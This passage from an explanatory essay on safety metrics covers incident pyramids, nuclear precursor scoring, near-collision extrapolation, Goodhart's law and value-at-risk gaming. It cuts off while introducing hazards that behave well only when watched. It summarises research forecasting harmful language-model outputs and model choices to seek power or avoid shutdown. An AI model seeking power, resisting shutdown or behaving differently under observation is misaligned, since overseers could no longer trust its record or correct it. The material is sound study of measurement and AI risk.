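Manuele also claims more broadly that many serious injuries are unique events with complex causes that seldom appear in the records of frequent accidents. The evidence for this is weaker. He has read more than 1,700 investigation reports, but by his own account about 80% of them had inadequate information about causes. Reports that poor can't establish whether serious and minor accidents have different causes.

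He quotes a 2004 bulletin from DNV, a risk-management company, which warned that when companies manage small incidents well, those incidents become less frequent, but the rate of major accidents "stays the same, or even slightly increases". The quoted passage gives no figures. A slight increase would make sense if the work on small incidents took staff and money away from controlling larger hazards.

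### When a target reduces the reports

When a company rewards low injury rates, people can earn the reward by preventing injuries or by keeping them out of the records. According to Loud, a supervisor can, for example, argue that an injury needed only first aid, or class the injured person as a contractor. Often nobody has to falsify anything, because employees don't report their injuries for fear of spoiling a goal of zero injuries or costing the boss a bonus. General Motors stopped using incident metrics, partly because it recognised that they suppress reporting.

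American workplace injury and death rates were falling in the early 2000s. Some in the insurance business credited safer workplaces, while others suspected that financial pressures led some firms not to disclose accidents, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comp Injury, Death Rates Still Fall; Is Underreporting Or Safety Behind Stats?* (2003).

Minor injuries are much easier to hide than deaths, so financial pressure removes events mainly from the bottom of the pyramid. Recorded injuries therefore fall faster than deaths, even if the workplace has not changed.

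Concealment probably explains only part of the gap in Bell's figures, because explaining all of it would require a very large change in how many injuries companies recorded. If injuries really fell by 34%, as deaths did, the share recorded would have to fall by about 42%, for example from 80% of all injuries to 46%, to produce the 62% fall in the figures.

Loud cites two studies from 2012 which found that, in construction, American states with lower injury rates had higher death rates. Builders concealing injuries may explain part of this pattern, although differences in the type of building work could also produce it.

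A target can discourage near-miss reporting even more than injury reporting. An injured worker may need treatment or sick pay, and so has some reason to report the injury. A worker who is nearly hit by a falling hammer gains nothing personally by reporting it, and may spoil the team's record.

### Attention follows what is frequent

Even if it records injuries honestly, an organisation that manages by its injury rate tends to spend its money on the hazards that most affect that rate. A refinery manager might have enough money for only one of two projects. A campaign against tripping would prevent ten recordable injuries a year. A new relief system would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that could kill 15 people, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80.

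The relief system would save about one life every five years on average, but the injury rate would almost certainly not show it. If the manager chooses the campaign and stays in the post for five years, there is an 88% chance of no explosion in that time. The manager would then leave with a falling injury rate and probably a good reference, and the successor would inherit the old relief system.

Krause (2011), in *Accidents just happen?*, describes a hypothetical case that he says is all too common. A division celebrates record-low injury rates and its leaders collect bonuses. A few months later it has a death, an amputation and a severe burn, and nobody can understand why. Krause blames the measurement system, which had no place for the events that could have warned the leaders.

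Regulators can also overlook the risk of disaster. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates, though important, had reduced its attention to rarer, more catastrophic accidents (EHS Today, *CSB*, 2007). According to the Oil & Gas Journal, OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, even though fatal accidents there dated back to 1985.

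The pyramid makes this choice look responsible, because if preventing small accidents prevented large ones in proportion, the campaign against trips would also be the best protection against explosions. Loud cites a 2012 poll in which 86% of safety professionals considered Heinrich's theories completely or somewhat valid. He also objects to the cost of programmes in which employees observe each other's behaviour and record it on cards. A large company can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars just to set one up, and observers mostly find the repetitive, visible actions on their checklists, so they are unlikely to report a corroded pipe.

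### Accidents in very safe systems

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, makes a more pessimistic argument that would apply even to an industry with honest reports and sensible budgets. In a 2001 paper on almost totally safe transport systems, he put the limit on safety at about one disaster per ten million operations, such as flights. In his view, industries improve until they approach this limit and then stop, even if they add more rules and incident reporting.

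The exact number is not crucial. A later slide by Amalberti, in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, ranks activities by fatal risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, with scheduled flights, nuclear power and European railways among the safest. Barnett and Wang estimate that a passenger on an American domestic jet has about a one in seven million chance of dying per flight, which is close to the 2001 frontier.

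Amalberti argues that in a fairly dangerous industry, people die repeatedly from the same few failures, which incident reports reveal because the failures also happen without killing anyone. Once engineers have dealt with them, most of the remaining accidents are unusual combinations of small deviations. Each deviation looks trivial in a report because it couldn't cause an accident, or even a serious incident, alone. Elvik, who examines the argument using Norwegian railways, says it implies that the few accidents that still happen have little in common, so they offer little to learn from.

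A simple model shows how hard such a combination would be to spot. Suppose that 40 minor conditions, such as a late crew change or a faulty cabin light, can each affect a flight, and that each is present independently on 1% of flights. One particular set of three causes a crash. In a million flights there would be one crash on average and about 400,000 occurrences of the individual conditions. Even an analyst who looked only for pairs would find about 78,000, of which about 300 would include two of the three causes. Those 300 pairs are warnings, but 40 conditions can form 9,880 sets of three, and before the crash nobody knows which set would cause it.

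The model probably exaggerates the difficulty, because an engineer who understands aircraft would immediately rule out most of the combinations. Real conditions are also not independent. If tiredness causes several of them, they will occur together more often, and the airline can reduce the tiredness without knowing which combination is fatal.

A selection effect also makes incident reports look less useful than they are. Suppose an industry has 100 possible routes to disaster, and its reports reveal 90 of them in time for engineers to block them. Every disaster that still happens will come from the other ten, so an investigator who studies only disasters will find that reports never gave warning. Closing the reporting office on that evidence would be a mistake, because many of the 90 routes could reopen as equipment and staff changed. Amalberti's argument shows why we shouldn't treat an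 uneventful set of reports as proof of safety, but it is a poor reason to stop collecting them.

He also doubts that more procedures will help such an industry, because they can make it so rigid that staff cope badly with surprises. If he is right, responding to every minor report with a new rule could do harm.

### What the defenders reply

*Discussing Heinrich, Part 1*, by the practitioner Carsten Busch, argues that much of this criticism is aimed at a theory Heinrich never held. Heinrich compared an accident with *similar* accidents that had milder results. On that reading, BP's record of slips and falls was never evidence about explosions, and Texas City shows an error by BP's managers rather than by Heinrich. Busch makes the same objection to Manuele, who argues that serious and minor accidents have different causes without first restricting the comparison to accidents of the same kind.

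Busch doesn't defend the ratio either. He expects each type of incident to have its own proportions, and some to have no pyramid at all. When a train meets a worker on the track, for example, the worker usually either dies or escapes unhurt, and very few need only first aid, so a diagram of these events would look like an uneven hourglass. The fifth edition of Heinrich's book, a 1980 revision by Petersen and Nestor Roos, had already said that electricity and materials handling have different triangles.

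This is only partly convincing as a reading of Heinrich, because he did not add the word "similar" until his second edition. Manuele also quotes Heinrich as saying that accidents without injury typically have the same main causes as major injuries, which a reader could easily take as a claim about accidents in general.

Busch's version is much better advice than the one BP followed. Managers using it would have looked at the thinning pipes and the overdue equipment tests, which were relevant to explosions and which the company already had the means to find. The main difficulty in using it is deciding which accidents are similar before the severe one happens.

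### Choosing incidents by what they could have done

Many companies now try to make that decision through programmes to prevent serious injuries and fatalities. They select incidents by potential severity, which is the harm an incident could plausibly have done, regardless of the harm it did. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* (2021) recommends sorting near misses this way and dealing with the most dangerous first. It draws on a white paper from the Campbell Institute, the National Safety Council's centre for workplace safety.

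Suppose an employee sprains an ankle on a step, and a two-kilogram spanner falls 30 metres from a scaffold and lands beside a colleague. A conventional injury rate counts only the sprain. A reviewer who considers what could have happened would give priority to the spanner, because it could have killed the colleague. Investigators would then focus on why the spanner was loose and why anyone could walk underneath. The National Safety Council's *The Next Level of Workplace Safety* advises companies to redesign the work after such an investigation, because they can't make workplaces safer by "fixing the worker".

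Reviewers need a test that doesn't depend on how badly somebody was hurt, and they can use the energy involved. The spanner hits the ground with about 590 joules, 30 times the energy of a one-metre fall. Manuele doubts the pyramid but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a high energy source was present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contacts.

Energy is a less useful measure of danger when the hazard is a poison. For toxic gas in an enclosed space, the reviewer has to know what the gas does and which safeguards protect the employees. Reviewers can also disagree about which changes of circumstance are plausible. If a bonus depends on having few high-potential incidents, managers will have a reason to rate them as low-potential, and the reporting problem returns in a new form. The method is also poor at catching the accidents that worry Amalberti, because each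 contributing deviation has little potential for harm by itself and a reviewer may set it aside.

Despite these limits, using potential severity applies the common-cause assumption where it is most plausible, within a single hazard. Heinrich's idea survives only as a separate pyramid for each hazard, some of them oddly shaped. The table gives four examples.

| Hazard | Small events to study | Severe accident | Do injury rates give early warning? |
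|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips | Stumbles, bruises, sprains | Fatal head injury | Sometimes |
| Flammable liquids in pipes and vessels | Overfilled vessels, thinning pipes, small leaks | Explosion | Rarely |
| Toxic gas in an enclosed area | Detector faults, leaks, entry without a gas test | Several deaths from exposure | Rarely |
| Trains near track workers | Narrow escapes | Death | Rarely |

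A refinery with the first two hazards needs a separate record for each, because an improvement in one doesn't show that the other has improved. Even in the right record, a drop can be hard to interpret. If leaks fall from 20 a year to 10, the chance of an explosion may have halved, or it may have hardly changed because the leaks that stopped were the ones least likely to ignite. To find out which, engineers have to work out what else would have had to fail for each leak to cause an explosion, and how likely those failures were.

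## How do engineers estimate the chance of disaster from near misses?

For each near miss, engineers calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. This gives each near miss its own probability of disaster, so they don't need a fixed ratio between small and large events. When nobody can list the remaining safeguards, researchers may still be able to measure how close each near miss came to harm and extrapolate from the closest ones. Road-safety researchers do this with near collisions, and AI researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models.

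### Scoring a nuclear near miss

In 1978, a committee that had reviewed an early study of reactor risk urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme is meant to anticipate core damage, a disaster in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to break down.

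Power companies must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. They filed 165 reports in 2024, and an initial screening removed 141 of them, according to the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts studied the other 24 and classed nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

Engineers analyse an event by placing it on an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits at each safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch. They set the chance of failure to 1 for equipment that failed during the event. They use the normal failure rate for everything else, including equipment that worked, because it could have failed.

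Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and two barriers remain. The emergency generator has a 1% chance of failing to start. If it fails, the crew has a 5% chance of not restoring power in time.

| Emergency generator | Crew restores power in time | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.99 |
| Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.0095 |
| Fails | No | Core damage | 0.0005 |

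The storm did no harm, but it had a 5 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage. The multiplication behind this figure is valid only if 0.05 is the crew's failure rate when the generator has already failed. If a storm bad enough to stop the generator also blocked the roads, so that the crew failed half the time, the chance would be 50 in 10,000.

The result is the storm's conditional core damage probability. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines this as the probability of core damage given the initiating event that occurred, such as a loss of outside power, and allowing for further failures. Often, though, staff find a broken safeguard that had not been needed while it was broken. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the generator in the example had been broken for three months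 at a plant that loses outside power once every 20 years on average. The chance of losing power in those three months would be 0.0125. Multiplying this by the crew's failure rate of 0.05 gives a core damage probability of about 6 in 10,000, nearly all of it due to the fault.

An event is usually a precursor if either measure reaches 1 in a million. The agency calls it an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000, so the invented storm would be important but not significant.

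The most recent significant precursor on the agency's list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel had leaked, and the vessel's steel lid had corroded. If the lid had given way, pumps would have had to return the escaping water from a sump to the reactor, but debris could have clogged the sump and the pumps might also have failed. Analysts estimated that these faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. They had to consider the faults together because a leak is much more dangerous when the equipment that handles leaks is also faulty. A separate NRC programme assesses one lapse by a plant's operator at a time, so it would generally not combine faults with separate causes.

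A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 4 in 10. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to some cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. By this measure, the fire was 800 times as serious as the invented storm. A pyramid would put both in the same layer and count each once.

The scores are only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and analysts later scored the event at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. One accident can't prove that 1 in 1,000 was wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether the analysts overestimated how reliable operators are.

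### Adding up the scores

An analyst can add the scores to estimate how often an industry should expect core damage. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, which is 1,000 reactor-years, and have 20 events like the invented storm. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 20 × 0.0005, or 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The method is attractive because it can produce this estimate even if no accident has happened. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main aim was to evaluate the risk from all operating plants over a given period, not from each plant.

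The sum can count the same route to an accident twice. In the example, core damage requires both a loss of power and a broken generator. An analyst can estimate how often they coincide by multiplying the frequency of power losses by the chance that the generator is broken, or the frequency of broken generators by the chance of a power loss. Adding both sets of precursors therefore roughly doubles the estimated risk from this route. The NRC warns its analysts about a related form of double counting, in which they add the effect of planned maintenance to a plant model that already includes it.

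The sum can also leave risks out. Companies don't usually file a report when one of several parallel pumps fails, and analysts look back through a plant's other reports for at most a year to find overlapping faults. Most of the plant models omit fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts judge those less precisely, even though a fire caused one of the worst precursors on record. Analysts have only included earthquakes for all faults since 2018 and high winds since 2020, so a fault may score higher today than an identical fault did in 2010.

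Some excluded events are more dangerous than some that count. The threshold for initiating events can be higher than 1 in a million because it depends on how well each plant could cope with a standard loss of cooling. In 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but was excluded because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant qualified with a score of 4 in a million.

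Perhaps the most serious problem is that a few events dominate the total. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. If those two were equally severe and one had not happened, the total would have been about a third lower. A drop of that size could easily be luck, and the agency found no statistically significant trend in its yearly sum.

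### From near collisions to crashes

An event tree for a road junction would be very hard to draw, because drivers can brake, swerve or hesitate in many ways and nobody knows how often each response fails. But researchers can measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. One measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until the vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is the time gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* found a statistically significant relationship between counts of these gaps and the number of crashes.

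Researchers used to convert near collisions into expected crashes with a fixed ratio, like the one the incident pyramid assumes. Extreme value theory removes the need for this ratio, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains, and doesn't require crash records. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, a Purdue University dissertation, applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights, using eight-hour traffic recordings.

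Suppose a camera records a junction for a month. The time to collision falls below 1 second in 1,000 encounters, below 0.75 seconds in 100, below 0.5 seconds in 10 and below 0.25 seconds in 1. Encounters become ten times rarer each time the threshold drops by a quarter of a second. If the pattern continues, 0.1 encounters a month will reach zero, which is a collision, so the junction should have about one crash every ten months.

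Real measurements are rarely so regular, so researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.1 seconds, and fit a flexible curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the encounters that came closer. The curve gives the probability that such an encounter comes at least *y* seconds closer than the threshold as (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ controls how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, and the shape ξ controls how far the tail extends. Setting *y* equal to the threshold gives the probability that such an encounter is a collision. If ξ is negative, the curve stops σ/|ξ| seconds past the threshold, and anything closer has a probability of zero.

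Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested crash forecasts based on near collisions at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated one hour of morning rush-hour traffic at each junction five times, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They extrapolated from the simulated near collisions to estimate how often crashes would happen, then compared the estimates with police records for 2021 to 2023. Police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year at each junction.

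When the researchers fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the actual crash rates, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, three of the five forecasts fell within the intervals, but the average error was slightly smaller, at 0.56. Both approaches identified the junction with the most crashes. Two simpler, rule-based driving models produced no usable forecasts, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately not tuned them to the junctions.

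The test was not very demanding, because the confidence intervals were wide. A junction with three crashes in three years has an interval from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. The forecasts were unstable too. For one junction, the separate fits gave 1.79 crashes a year and the pooled fit gave 0.01, from the same simulated traffic. At another, the pooled curve stopped about a quarter of a second short of a collision, which implied that crashes were impossible, but the police had recorded two.

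### Rare behaviour in language models

A language model can pass a safety test and still fail in use, because its users send far more queries than the testers did. A test may contain a thousand queries, while the most widely used models receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, used extreme value theory to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

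Their equivalent of time to collision is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. A tester learns very little from one refusal, but can sample many answers to the same query or use the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely a specific harmful answer was.

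Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to obtain the instructions. They treated 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, and tried to forecast the highest probability that any single deployment query would elicit a harmful answer. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers and checking each one.

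To make a forecast, they took the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the ten scores and extended it to the number of queries in the deployment.

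For example, suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the most dangerous query in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer 1 time in 100, and the most dangerous in 100,000 should do so 1 time in 10. A tester who tried each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answers.

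Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of those errors were probably in forecasts of tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

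The method did better than a simpler one that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

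A deployment can also be dangerous even if each query carries very little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten using 1,000 test queries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid a shutdown. Their forecasts of the share of prompts that would lead the model to choose such an option were off by about one power of ten on average, compared with about four for the log-normal method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended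 situations.

The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. A deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000, and the results can't show whether the line stays straight that far.

Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. If a model gives a harmful answer to some query 1 time in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

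Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a method that, like an event tree, breaks a rare outcome into a series of more common steps. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long answer, and 1 in 10 of those answers is extremely long, then 1 prompt in 100 produces an extremely long answer. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often prompts caused 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to produce wastefully long answers. But they generated the prompts by turning random numbers into words, and the results depended heavily on how they did so. They warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's simulations, which use realistic conversations, lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

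### What these methods assume

All these methods require analysts to know the paths to disaster. Nuclear analysts can only score paths that are in their models or that they think to add. Time to collision doesn't measure the danger to a car that skids off an empty road. Jones and colleagues had to define the harmful behaviour before they could measure its probability, so their forecasts could not cover a type of harm nobody had thought of.

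The methods also assume that failure rates can be estimated from past data. An engineer can test a generator every month and learn how often it fails to start, but the result is useful only if the generator will be about as reliable next year. Liu and colleagues scaled up from a weekday rush hour to every hour of the year, including nights, when traffic is much lighter. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that people trying to misuse a model don't adjust their queries in response to its answers.

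Finally, the disasters must arise from the same process as the near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes this as an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the pattern continues to levels nobody has observed. It could fail if most near collisions involve alert drivers who brake late but most crashes involve drivers who are asleep. Something similar happened in the Leeds simulations. Extrapolating from near collisions gave 4.25 crashes a year at the most dangerous junction, reasonably close to the real figure of 2.67. But the simulated cars crashed at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year, more than 10,000 times the extrapolated figure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the driving model's training data included too few crashes for it to learn how people cause them.

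According to the NRC, the precursor programme doesn't evaluate security-related reports. Unlike a corroding nozzle, a saboteur might look for the route with the weakest barriers. Any hazard that adapts to its defences can make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones.

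## What changes when a hazard adapts to detection and correction?

When a hazard adapts, a fall in small failures is much weaker evidence that the danger has fallen. Someone may have removed the causes of the failures, but four other processes can produce the same record. Repairs can remove the faults that are easy to find and leave the rest. A limit on how often losses occur can lead to larger losses. A good record can persuade people to trust a system with more and riskier work. A hazard may also behave well only while someone is watching.

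Only concealment normally involves an intention to deceive. Repairs can spoil the record of a machine that has no goals at all.

### Repairs remove the faults that are easiest to find

Suppose a machine has 100 faults. Inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each of 80 faults, perhaps because those faults cause obvious errors, and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 20. Engineers repair every fault the inspectors find. On average, 8 easy faults and 19 hard ones remain, so the share that is hard to find rises from 20% to about 70%. The table shows the results of two more inspections.

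| Inspection | Faults found and repaired | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Hard share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| First | 73 | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Second | 8.2 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 96% |
| Third | 1.6 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 99.5% |

The third inspection finds 98% fewer faults than the first, but 17 faults remain, so a manager who tracked only the findings would wrongly think that the machine was almost free of faults. If only the hard faults can cause a disaster, the first round of repairs removed 73% of all faults but only 5% of the disaster risk.

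Each repair still makes the machine safer, because nobody has added a fault. But the findings have become a worse guide to the remaining faults. Repeating the same inspection helps little, since the third inspection finds fewer than one hard fault on average. A different method with a 50% chance of finding each hard fault would find about nine at that point.

### When a safety record becomes a target

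Something similar happens when people choose between systems instead of repairing one. Suppose a company builds 50 versions of a program and releases the one that fails least often in testing. That version is probably better than average, but the tests probably also missed more of its faults by chance.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models this problem as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, such as a test score, G is the true goal, such as safety, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Choosing the highest M favours both a high G and a high ξ. How much the choice improves G depends on how common very large discrepancies are.

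If the discrepancies between the measure and the goal follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that the measure loses its value extremely slowly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are common enough to dominate the top scores. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so selecting more strictly makes the result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful.

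They also give a rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few safety measures could approach. These figures assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes.

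Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers, and the table applies them to safety records.

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
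| Regressional | The measure contains error, and choosing high scores favours the error too | The program with the best test results was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal only within an ordinary range | Fewer reports may mean a safer plant, but a plant with none may have stopped reporting |
| Causal | The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other | Thicker gloves reduce hand injuries but not roof falls |
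| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | A supervisor records a serious cut as first aid |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional errors are the easiest to handle, because a statistician who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range. Only adversarial errors require an agent with its own goals.

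### When limits on frequent losses allow larger ones

Banks often control their losses with a measure called value at risk. If a bank's one-month value at risk is £10 million at the 1% level, it has a 1% chance of losing more than £10 million in a month. The figure doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational investor would behave under a value-at-risk limit, which allows final wealth to fall below a set floor only with some small probability. The investor chooses investments to maximize the expected utility of final wealth, where each extra pound is worth less to a richer investor.

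In good outcomes, the investor behaves much like an investor without a limit. In moderately bad outcomes, the investor buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. In the worst outcomes, whose combined probability is exactly what the limit permits, the investor buys no protection, because protection against those outcomes costs the most and the limit doesn't require it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor starts with £100 and may have at most a 1% chance of finishing below £90.

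| Outcome | Probability | Final wealth without the limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | £104 | £103 |
| Bad | 9% | £84 | £90 |
| Worst | 1% | £65 | £64 |

The limit cuts the chance of losing more than £10 from 10% to 1%. But the worst loss grows from £35 to £36, because the investor protected against the bad outcome by giving up £1 in each of the others, including the worst. Someone who recorded only how often losses exceeded £10 would see a large improvement.

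In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, losses in the worst outcomes were 1% to 10% larger with a value-at-risk limit than without one, a small increase for a rule that makes large losses much rarer. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under an alternative rule that limits the expected size of losses as well as their probability.

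The model assumes that the investor can trade continuously and buy protection against any outcome, that prices move without sudden jumps, and that a single limit applies to wealth at the end of the period. Later researchers found that the result depends on these assumptions. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the possibility of price jumps leads the investor to buy fuller protection, which reduces the problem.

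*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* makes the more fundamental objection that banks commonly recalculate value at risk as they trade, and that the problem disappears when the limit applies to the recalculated figure. Basak and Shapiro had claimed that many of their results survive when the limit applies repeatedly, but their article left out the details. The disagreement matters outside finance because it concerns how closely somebody has to watch an optimizing system to stop it from moving risk to where the measure can't detect it.

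The answer also depends on the system's objective. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, consider a trader who shares in profits through a bonus but can walk away from a large loss. Such a trader would like a bet with a 99.5% chance of winning £100 and a 0.5% chance of losing £30,000. The bet loses about £50 on average, but it satisfies a 1% limit on the chance of loss, and a trader who makes it once a month has a 94% chance of a year without a loss.

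A single limit at the end of the period can't restrain this trader at all, even if it applies to the average size of the worst losses. Limits throughout the period can work if they are strict enough, because they cap how much the trader can invest at any moment. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that even these limits fail if the trader can also use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The trader can then keep replacing one risky contract with another while satisfying the limit at every moment. So a check that works on a system with few options may stop working when the system gains more options.

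Danielsson (2002) argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that statistics from calm periods are a poor guide to a crisis, because market prices depend on how traders behave, and traders behave differently in one.

Outside finance, risk can also shift toward rare, severe events wherever a system optimizes a score that ignores severity. Suppose a program schedules factory work to minimize the number of stoppages. A ten-minute stop to oil a machine counts as one stoppage, and so does a breakdown that destroys the production line. If the program skips the oiling, the factory will have fewer stoppages in most years and occasionally a disastrous one. The program has no intent to hide anything, and it needs no information about severity to produce this result.

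### When a good record leads to greater reliance

A system can become more reliable and still do more harm, because people respond to its record by using it more. Expected harm is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year and the agent fails at 5% of them. An upgrade cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, so the company assigns it 100,000 tasks a year. Many of these are riskier than the old ones, such as paying invoices, so the average failure now does four times as much harm.

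| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| After the upgrade | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |

The agent is ten times as reliable, but expected harm is four times as high. The failure rate would have had to fall to 0.125% to keep expected harm at 500.

The company may still have been right, because expected harm per task has fallen by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02, and the additional tasks may be worth more than the additional harm. But if an incident programme tracked only the failure rate, the danger would appear to have fallen by 90%. The people hurt by the failures would care more about the total harm.

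Here the users do most of the adapting. The agent needs no intent, and its improvement is real. The main difficulty is that a failure rate measured on the old tasks may not apply to the new ones. If the agent's 0.5% failure rate comes from drafting emails, it is weak evidence of how often the agent will pay the wrong supplier.

A widely used system can change the conditions it was tested under. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation program whose suggestions gradually alter what its user likes. Even in this very simple model, optimizing the measure can end up harming the true goal. They argue that tests on fixed data can't reveal this problem because the data don't respond to the program.

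### What a clean record shows if the hazard can hide

Drivers who brake for speed cameras and then accelerate can have clean records, because even cameras that work perfectly only record how people drive near them. An incident record has the same weakness if the hazard behaves differently when somebody is watching.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should change an observer's opinion. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is

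P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

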